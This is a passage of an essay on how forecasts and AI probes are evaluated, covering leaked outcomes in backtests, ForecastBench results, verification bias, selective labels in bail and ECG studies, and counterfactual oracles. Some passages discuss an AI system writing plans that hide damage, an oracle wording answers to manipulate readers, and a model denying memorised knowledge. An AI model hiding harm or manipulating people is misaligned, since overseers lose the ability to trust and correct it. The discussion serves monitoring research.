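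These results are floors in Garg's sense, since they show how well answers can be predicted from the wording alone. A decoder that scores 80% on the news questions may do so without forecasting the events. Activations also encode wording, so a probe fitted on such questions can pick up the same cues. Some researchers add altered copies of each question that resolve the opposite way. This stops a forecaster from scoring well by always answering "yes", but the questions remain as oddly specific as before.

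Questions generated from later news articles can leave out companies that have failed. Suppose a company shuts down early in 2025. In 2024 it was reasonable to ask what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been $0. But journalists stop writing about the company once it has closed, so a question generator working from articles of late 2025 is unlikely to produce that question. If 5 of 100 companies fail and the archive covers only the other 95, a decoder that never predicts a failure will be right every time, and its record won't show whether it can give early warning of a supplier's collapse.

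### Search results that contain the future

Forecasters usually do better with background reading, so in a backtest the tester lets them search the web but restricts the results to pages from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The pages may all have predated the limit, but today's search engine ranks old pages using later information about their importance, and filtering out individual pages can't correct the ranking.

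More often, the pages themselves contain later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They limited each search to dates before the question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that date. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with a major clue raised these figures to 71% and 81%. The grades exactly matched human labels on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. A forecaster that reads ten pages instead of a hundred would encounter fewer leaks.

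The pages leaked later information in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The hardest page to filter was a CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran, which ran to 2025 and listed no war. That is enough to answer a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, although no single sentence states the answer.

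El Lahib and colleagues then gave a forecasting model pages to use in answering 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained a major clue or the answer. On these questions, almost all the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. The researchers had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect of leaks over a whole archive would be smaller.

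The model may also remember the outcome from its training. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff as guidance for users, but training can include some later information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had in October discussed a possible meeting. A safer limit is the model's release date, provided nobody has changed its weights or instructions since.

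Because of leaks like these, a probe can read a memorised election result from the activations. The probe has then read the model correctly, and the claim is true, but this is no reason to trust the model's predictions about the next election. Asking the model whether it has memorised the result is not an adequate safeguard because, as the GPT-4o example suggests, a model may answer no even when a different prompt would elicit the result.

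### Measuring the leak

The usual check for memorised outcomes is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, testers suspect a leak. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the outcomes, but four of the five failed the check, with differences of up to 0.061 Brier points between earlier and later questions. Models know more about the period just after their training data ends than about later periods, which is a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions the tester has.

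They propose two ways of bringing in outside information. The first uses a known training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there suggests leakage. The second uses a comparable model that can't have seen the outcomes. If the suspect model's advantage on earlier questions is 0.08 and the clean model's is 0.05, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03, provided both models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate.

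To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes only for the first copy. The first copy did no better than the second on questions for which it had seen no documents stating the outcome. Its advantage rose steadily with the number of such documents, reaching 0.063 Brier points at 64 per question.

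Even a faint memory can inflate a score considerably. Suppose that leaked information moves an honest forecast p a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y), so the squared error falls by

(p − y)² × w(2 − w).

If a model would forecast 0.4 without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, reduces the squared error to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what a perfect memory would give. The formula also implies that leakage helps most when the forecast without it would have been furthest from the truth. In the experiment with two copies, the gain at the highest dose was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. A leaky backtest is therefore most misleading about surprising events, which are the ones people would most want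 to be warned about.

When Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to released models, they found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over a set of archived live forecasts dropped by 0.078 Brier points at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. Subtracting this figure from the model's score could overcorrect, because in the experiment with planted outcomes this kind of estimate was about twice the true average inflation. They found no significant leakage in the other models at their cutoffs, but most of these tests could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

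Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in a model's written reasons instead. They split the reasons into separate claims and find the earliest date on which each claim was public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value φ, which is the average change in the forecast when that claim is added. The leakage rate is

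Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓ is 1 for a claim from after the chosen date and 0 otherwise. If three claims have Shapley values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is a leak, the rate is 50%.

On questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, the leakage rate without search was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Date-restricted search raised the rates to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. These figures cover only what the models wrote. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecast can change while the written reasoning does not, so a low leakage rate in the written reasons would not show that a probe that reads the activations is free of leakage.

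### Questions that could have gone either way

To avoid one-sided questions, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the tester could have verified every possible answer by the scoring date. The question about the Queen could not be used until her hundredth birthday in 2026, and the one about Sudan could not be used until 2036. In the ten-year example, a tester scoring after one year would have to discard all 1,000 questions, including the 30 with known answers. The tester could instead ask whether each event will happen within one year. All 1,000 questions would then resolve, 30 as "yes" and 970 as "no", and the decoder that always answers "yes" would score 3%.

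Scoring forecasts against known outcomes makes the score trustworthy but rules out every question with a long horizon. To avoid memorised outcomes, the remaining questions must also resolve after the model's training cutoff, and the time between a model's cutoff and its replacement by a newer one has been shrinking. Testers could keep an old model and score it on ten-year questions a decade later, but by then few people would care how good it was.

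Short-term questions are also scarcer than they seem. Manifold produced between 1,000 and 6,000 resolved questions a month in the second half of 2024. Many were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?", and in every month over half had fewer than 12 forecasters. Researchers often drop questions with few forecasters, but Paleka and colleagues found that this also removes many reasonable ones, especially those that resolve quickly. A smaller set gives a less certain score. Events in the same period are also related, so one election result can decide dozens of questions. A forecaster that bet confidently on the right winner may then rank first by luck. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

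### ForecastBench

Outcomes can't leak into a live test because they aren't known yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of this kind that releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are templates filled in with published statistics, such as whether a share price or the number of protests in a country will have risen by a given date. Each template question has up to eight deadlines, from 7 days to 10 years away. The figure on the chosen date settles the question either way, so template questions satisfy Paleka and colleagues' rule once that date arrives. Market questions often don't, because many can resolve early in only one direction.

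In the first round, in July 2024, the best language model was less accurate (p < 0.001) than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

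The benchmark reports a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier) × 100. Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026).

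The superforecasters' score fell by almost five points although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty, and the pool of questions had become harder. The humans and the newest AI systems have answered no questions in common, so comparing their scores depends on this adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to comparing new systems with a human result from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

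A test in which humans and AI systems answered the same questions had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far from significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had been ahead by 20 points. On questions of this type, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

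It is less clear how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from their own forecasting, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster that simply repeated this price would score about 70.9, at least as high as 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. In a larger set of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of entries tested, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

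Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This gives a reasonable early estimate of accuracy on average, because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears. But a decoder that reports the crowd's opinion, as a human simulator reports the judge's, will score almost perfectly while the crowd's opinion holds steady, even when the crowd is wrong.

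A live test also has to wait for its questions to resolve. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that only a fraction of ForecastBench questions had resolved, mostly template questions with the shortest horizons. Dominus found that in half of the resolved forecasts on market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered the matter nearly settled. The one-year template questions from July 2024 came due in July 2025. The three-year ones come due in July 2027, and the ten-year ones in 2034.

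### From one year to ten or twenty-five

A one-year test would give the same score to decoders that agree about the first year, even if their ten-year forecasts differ widely. Suppose a decoder correctly gives each event in the earlier example a 3% chance of happening in the first year. The ten-year probability is also 3% if the risk then disappears, but 26% if the risk stays constant. If the risk doubles every year, as it might for a corroding bridge, the event is about 99% likely within six years.

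We therefore need evidence on whether good short-range forecasters also do well at long range, but very few studies have lasted long enough to provide it. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecasts resolved in 2022. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers focused on things that change slowly and rarely, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run.

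Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on the topics where expertise gave no advantage at short range. This mildly supports using short-range tests, topic by topic. If a decoder can't beat a simple baseline on a subject over one year, there is little reason to trust it over ten. Beating the baseline over one year is weaker evidence that it can be trusted over ten, because the study covers few topics and concerns human experts. Nuclear proliferation and border changes are also so rare that predicting no change is right most of the time, so even a long record contains few events that would distinguish a good forecaster from one who always predicts no change.

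Luke Muehlhauser looked for broader evidence in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its main finding is that it is hard to learn much from past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was secret, unreliable or hard to find, or the agency that had measured the quantity might have stopped. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, without which calibration can't be tested, and most exercises had no simple baseline for comparison.

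Even numerical forecasts can be hard to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast total was only about 4% too high, but the forecast increase was more than 10% too high. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on a margin of error that nobody stated. Such difficulties also affect which forecasts get scored. Population is among the easiest quantities to check decades later, because governments have counted people throughout, but it also changes slowly enough to be fairly easy to predict.

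Researchers who can't wait for long-range forecasts to resolve sometimes score the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups had disagreed widely about the long-term risks, but they did about equally well overall on the near-term questions, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's view.

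A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to a different subject either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, observes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander points to many similar misses. All the errors were underestimates, so scores averaged over politics, sport and economics would not have revealed them.

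Some questions never resolve. If someone asks how a tax cut would affect unemployment and the government doesn't cut the tax, no event will show whether the forecast was right. Researchers can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities on unresolved questions are logically consistent, for example whether those for an event and its opposite add up to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study such "what if" questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the range of outcomes with and without the change. Applying the results to real policies requires assuming that forecasters lose about as much accuracy on "what if" questions in the real world as they do in the game.

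## Verification that depends on the prediction: lessons from medicine and bail

When people use a probe to look for trouble, they mostly investigate what it flags, so the checked readings give a distorted picture of its accuracy. Doctors face the same problem because they order biopsies mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. Statisticians have had a simple correction since 1983, which works if someone also checks a random sample of the unflagged cases, although the answer is imprecise when that sample contains few misses. The correction fails when people choose cases using information that nobody recorded, as judges do when they decide whom to release on bail. Warnings that people act on are even harder to score, because when someone prevents a disaster, there is no record of whether the warning was right.

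### Investigating what the probe flags

In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. To measure either, researchers need to know who is ill, which often takes an invasive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above some threshold, so researchers have little information on how many men below it have cancer. Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy that occurs because the test result influences which cases are verified.

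Suppose a probe reads whether a plan written by an AI system hides damage that it would cause. Of 10,000 plans, 200 are harmful. The probe flags 500 plans, of which 160 are harmful, so it misses 40 harmful plans among the other 9,500. The company investigates all the flagged plans and a random 5% of the others, or 475 plans. On average, this sample will contain 2 of the 40 missed plans. If the investigators make no mistakes, they find the following:

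| | Found harmful | Found harmless | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 340 | 0 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 473 | 9,025 |

The investigated plans alone give a sensitivity of 160/162, or 99%, and a specificity of 473/813, or 58%. The true figures are 160/200, or 80%, and 9,460/9,800, or 96.5%. The investigators looked at every plan the probe flagged but only one in twenty of those it passed. Their sample therefore left out most of the harmful plans the probe missed, which made the sensitivity too high, and most of the harmless plans it rightly passed, which made the specificity too low. If they had investigated only flagged plans, the calculated sensitivity would have been 100% and the specificity 0%, however accurate the probe was.

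An easier approach is to count an unflagged plan as harmless unless damage comes to light. Medical researchers sometimes do something similar. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for detecting blood clots, in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared during follow-up. Using a weaker standard for negative results tends to make a test look better than it is. If damage from only 10 of the 40 missed plans surfaced, the probe's sensitivity would appear to be 160/170, or 94%. This shortcut is especially risky for a probe meant to detect hidden damage, because well-hidden damage is unlikely to surface.

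### Weighting each case by its chance of being checked

The correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 relies on the fact that some of the measured figures are already right. Among flagged plans, 160 out of 500 are harmful, or 32%. Among unflagged plans, the random sample puts the share at 2 out of 475, or 0.42%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that such shares are unbiased as long as only the test result determines who gets checked. Bayes' rule then converts them into sensitivity. If H means that a plan is harmful and F that the probe flags it,

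sensitivity = P(H | F) P(F) / [P(H | F) P(F) + P(H | not F) P(not F)].

The probe flags 5% of plans, so the numerator is 0.32 × 0.05, or 0.016. The second term in the denominator is 0.0042 × 0.95, or about 0.004. The result is 0.016/0.020, or 80%, which is correct.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer and also works for more complicated sampling. Each investigated plan counts as 1/π plans, where π is the chance that investigators would check it. Flagged plans have a π of 1 and count once, while unflagged plans have a π of 0.05 and count 20 times. The 2 missed plans therefore count as 40 and the 473 harmless unflagged plans as 9,460, so sensitivity is 160/200 and specificity is 9,460/9,800.

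To see why this works in general, let hᵢ be 1 if plan i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if investigators check it and 0 otherwise. The weighted count of harmful plans is

Σ vᵢhᵢ/πᵢ.

Since vᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, its average value is πᵢ, which cancels the πᵢ in the denominator. The expected count is therefore Σ hᵢ, the true number of harmful plans. The chance of being checked can differ from plan to plan, for instance rising with the probe's score, as long as the company knows each chance and none is zero. Overlap is the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. If the company never investigates plans with very low scores, weighting the other plans cannot correct for the missing ones.

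The correction can reverse a conclusion. Cronin and Vickers describe a hypothetical screening programme in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%, which means the scan misses about 43% of cancers rather than 9%.

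### Two missed plans are very few

Because each missed plan in the sample counts as 20, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on luck:

| Missed plans found in the sample | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 62% |

Even with 40 missed plans in the population, a 5% sample has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of containing none, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. A standard 95% interval for 2 cases in 475 runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%, or between 5 and 144 missed plans among the 9,500. The sensitivity could therefore be as low as 160/304, or 53%, or as high as 160/165, or 97%. The specificity estimate is based on hundreds of harmless plans and stays at about 96.5% throughout this range.

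Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulated screening studies with 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive examination. The test's true AUROC was 0.750, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860 in the middle 95% of runs. A study of just 100 patients, all given the definitive examination, would have been about as precise. The usual 95% intervals, computed by drawing repeatedly from the observed cases, contained the true AUROC only 77% of the time. If the observed cases include no misses, neither will any of the draws.

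Published studies have had this problem. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. They mention one possible solution, which is to examine a random sample of patients with negative results, large enough to find a reasonable number of missed cases. In medicine, this means performing invasive procedures on people who probably don't need them, while for plans it mostly means paying experts to read harmless documents. A later section covers how many plans to check.

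The sample also has to be random. Suppose the investigators instead pick the 475 unflagged plans that look most suspicious to them, and find 20 of the 40 missed ones. Counting each as 20 would imply 400 missed plans and a sensitivity of 29%, when the true figure is 80%. The weights are wrong because the suspicious plans had a much higher chance than 5% of being picked. The company could estimate those chances and adjust the weights if the investigators had recorded what made them suspicious, but often nobody does.

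### Judges act on facts that the data lack

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this situation in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial or commits another crime only if the judge releases the defendant. Such outcomes are called selective labels because an earlier decision determines whether anyone can observe them. The problem also affects loans, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It remains a problem for AI because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system usually come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

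Judges also see things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half are calm in court, and 10% of them would reoffend if released. The other half are agitated, and 50% of them would. The judge releases 450 of the calm defendants and 50 of the agitated ones. Of the 500 released, 45 calm and 25 agitated defendants reoffend, a rate of 14%. If all 1,000 were released, the rate would be 30%, and among the 500 the judge jailed it would be 46%.

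Weighting cannot close this gap if the data contain only the record. Every defendant has the same record and half were released, so each released defendant gets a weight of 2. This doubles the 70 reoffenders to 140 and the 500 released defendants to 1,000, so the rate is still 14%. If the data included demeanour, the calm defendants would get a weight of 1/0.9 and the agitated ones a weight of 10. The weighted number of reoffenders would then be 50 + 250 = 300 out of 1,000, which is the correct 30%. The correction works only if it accounts for everything that both influenced the judge and predicts the outcome.

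This missing information is a problem even in a very large dataset. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that weighting can recover an algorithm's accuracy and fairness if the recorded facts fully account for the selection and every kind of case has some chance of being selected (overlap). Without such assumptions, the data may be compatible with a range of answers. They also warn that the accuracy figures companies compile for regulators may leave out the cases that matter most to policy.

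De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap can also fail. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no outcomes for them. They propose filling such gaps with the experts' own judgement wherever experts almost always agree. They tried this on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff investigate some reports and dismiss others. The researchers labelled a report as not leading to the child's removal from home if staff investigated reports of that kind less than 5% of the time.

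Relying on expert agreement is sensible if the experts agree because they are right. For decoded beliefs, it would bring back the SmartVault problem, because a human simulator would match the agreed labels even where all the experts had overlooked the same kind of harm.

### What a lenient judge reveals

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, which partly makes up for the missing information. One judge might detain a defendant whom another would release, and the second judge's cases show what such defendants do after release. Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on these differences in a method called contraction, which uses the outcomes of a lenient judge's cases to compare an algorithm with a strict judge.

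Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 200 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 130 reoffend. Researchers can then remove from the lenient judge's 900 the 200 whom an algorithm rates most dangerous. The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 90 of the 200 reoffended, the remaining 700 include 110 reoffenders, so the algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge with 20 fewer reoffenders. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach on bail data and showed that an algorithm could do better than some judges.

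Contraction leaves out the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. To estimate the reoffending rate for everyone, researchers need a further assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets released without being related to how risky the defendants are. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in reoffenders by the difference in releases:

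(0.20 − 0.13) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.35.

This is a good estimate for the kind of defendant the judges disagree about, provided the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. It equals the rate for all defendants only under a condition that Chen and colleagues consider too strong for most purposes. Roughly, among defendants with the same record, the unrecorded facts that make the judges disagree must be unrelated to risk. The example violates that condition because the judges disagree mostly about riskier defendants. As a result, the formula gives 35%, although the overall rate can't exceed 30%. Even if all 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained would have reoffended, the total would be 300 out of 1,000.

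A company could get similar evidence about a probe by randomly assigning plans to investigation teams, one of them far more thorough than the others. The thorough team's findings would show how much harm the others were missing, even if nobody could explain how the teams chose their cases. But the company would still learn nothing about kinds of plans that no team investigated.

### Heart attacks that the heart trace does not show

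In the bail example, selection made the measured rate too low. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows that selection can also reverse a model's ranking. The study examined models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition only by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries. Some forms leave clear marks on an ECG, but one form, unstable angina, may leave none.

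The researchers further trained three general ECG models on 2,437 emergency visits to an urban hospital in which the patient had catheterisation. The models had to predict which patients would then receive a stent or bypass surgery, and they had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 on patients who had catheterisation. The hospital's data also included 65,854 visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers checked which of these patients had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The same models had AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478 for these events, which means they tended to give higher scores to patients who did not have one. They were also worse than chance at predicting deaths.

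The likely cause is how doctors choose patients for catheterisation. They may order the procedure because of an abnormal ECG alone, but they order it for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a worrying blood test result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore an unusually sick group, and a model trained on tested patients may learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign, even though it is reassuring in the untested population.

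Schubert and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation. In one setting, 70% of the ill patients had a form of illness that the ECG could not show, and doctors chose whom to test based partly on a clinical sign hidden from the model. The formulas imply that among tested patients, about 75% of those with the most normal ECGs were ill, compared with 56% of those with the most abnormal ones. Among untested patients, the corresponding figures were about 14% and 56%. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore have ranked the untested patients in the reverse order of their actual risk.

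The researchers then tried to repair the model by weighting. With weights calculated from the ECG alone, its AUROC on untested patients stayed at 0.378. Weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested, which accounts for the hidden sign, raised it to 0.638, but nobody in a real hospital knows those chances. A model trained to predict only the illness that an ECG can show also reached 0.638 without weights.

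To test that second remedy on real patients, the researchers trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, each for a different diagnosis, and applied them to the emergency visits:

| Diagnosis the model learned | AUROC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUROC for a cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blockage of an artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern | 0.638 | 0.693 |
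| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

Anyone choosing among these models by their scores on catheterised patients would have picked the one that predicted any acute coronary syndrome, but that model was almost useless on untested patients.

The evidence has some gaps. The outcome differs between the two groups of patients, and some cardiac events are unrelated to a missed diagnosis. The unstable angina model also ranked cardiac events worse than chance among catheterised patients, with an AUROC of 0.402, so it failed on tested patients as well as untested ones. But the broad models failed on several outcomes in the way the simulation predicts.

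The same reversal could happen to a probe trained on investigated plans. Some plans cause damage that the AI system did not foresee, so no probe can read it from the system's activations. If investigators open an innocent-looking plan only after an employee raises the alarm, most of the innocent-looking plans they open may turn out to be harmful. A probe trained on their findings could learn that innocent-looking activations indicate harm. It would score well on investigated plans and mislead people about all the others. Training only on damage that the system had the information to foresee would reduce the risk, but investigators would have to record whether the system had that information.

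### Warnings that people act on

People may change a future event by responding to a prediction about it. The earlier cases were different because the facts existed whether or not anyone checked them. For example, a plan that hides damage does so before anyone investigates, and the company can examine the plan before stopping it.

Suppose a probe predicts that 100 bridges will fail within a year, and 60 of them would have failed without repairs. The owners repair all 100, which prevents 54 of the 60 failures. Only 6 bridges fail, so the predictions appear to be right 6% of the time instead of 60%. Inspectors can establish whether a bridge had cracks, but not whether it would have failed that year without repairs. If researchers then retrained the probe on these outcomes, it would learn to associate the signs of a failing bridge with a safe year and stop predicting failures.

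Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. When doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The death seems to confirm the prognosis, but nobody can know whether the patient would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients admitted to hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, it was impossible to know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support for this reason or because they had died of another complication. A model trained to treat all these deaths as failures to recover largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

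Shen and colleagues had expert estimates to substitute for the missing outcomes. Three to five experts had read each of the 1,429 patients' cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers scored their models separately on the patients with known outcomes and on agreement with the experts about the others. Models with similar AUROCs on the known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the other patients, and bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates help reveal such differences but cannot be used to determine which model is right, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

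### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to score predictions without letting anyone's response to them affect the outcome. The method is meant for an oracle, a very capable AI system that only answers questions but might word its answers to manipulate the people reading them. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer.

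1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. The answer goes to an automated system, and no human ever reads it. The system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

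If the reward is −(F − o)², a version of the Brier score for quantities, its expected value when an erasure occurs is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o cannot influence F, and the oracle cannot change the first term. The second term is largest when o equals E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody sees the answer. The oracle has no advance information about whether an erasure will occur, so this is also the best answer to give when people will read it. For a bridge, this answer is the chance of failure if nobody heeds the warning, which is what the owner needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that predictions about future risks should be self-negating, meaning that people hear them and prevent the harm.

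Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts would score best by forecasting 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3, or 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to forecast 6. As the design intends, its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

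Developers could use the same scheme to collect clean data on a probe, even though a probe has no goals. Random erasure would remove verification bias because every prediction would have the same known chance of being scored. It would also prevent anyone from acting on the scored predictions.

The drawback is that the bridge authority must suppress some true warnings. Suppose 60% of warnings are right, and the authority wants to estimate that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It would need to suppress about 24 warnings, since √(0.6 × 0.4/24) is 0.1, and about 14 of those bridges would fail. Few authorities would agree to this, and the estimate would still be rough. Suppressing warnings less often would reduce the harm per year, but the authority would need longer to reach 24, and about 14 bridges would still fail.

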